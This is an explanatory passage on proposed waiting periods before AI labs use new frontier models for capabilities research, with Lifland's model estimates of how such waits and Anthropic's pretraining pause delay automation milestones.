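Laboratories can also slow the loop on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed a legal speed limit meant to stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement. After a company develops a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

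A laboratory that waits to use its newest models does its research with older ones. If better models alone raise the research labor from a given set of chips 10× a year, a 75-day wait cuts that labor by a factor of 1.6, and a 14-day wait cuts it by a factor of 1.09. With a labor weight of 0.55, research effort is about 23% lower with the 75-day wait and 5% lower with the 14-day wait.

The wait leaves a × c and b unchanged, so a loop above the threshold still accelerates. But the equation no longer produces infinite progress by a fixed date, because research during any 75 days can use only models that existed before those days began. A fixed wait also matters more as progress speeds up. It has little effect when a new generation takes a year, but it can become the main limit when a generation takes a month.

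*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Model to estimate the effect of both waits and of Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
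| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The first milestone is delayed by about the length of the wait, and the second by more because the lost progress compounds. Lifland assumes, generously, that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could still use minor upgrades immediately, which would shorten the delay. Lifland also stresses that these medians come from wide distributions.

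Postponing pretraining may delay dangerous capabilities by much less time than the postponement itself. Anthropic moved the start of its next run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities is only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

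The two judgments are compatible, because a six-week delay in pretraining can make a company lose its lead without slowing its research much. Anthropic's agents and researchers keep working during the delay, and the freed chips can run experiments, so the new model benefits from six more weeks of ideas when training starts. A waiting period slows the research itself, which is why 14 days of waiting delays the milestones more than six weeks without pretraining.

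For the same reason, Lifland prefers limits on the compute that companies can use for AI research, and thinks the waiting period should be longer than 90 days. If the delay stayed proportional to the waiting period, postponing full automation of AI research by a year would take a wait of well over a year. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A country that imposed such a long wait alone would probably lose its lead, so Lifland argues that a slowdown of several years requires an international agreement.
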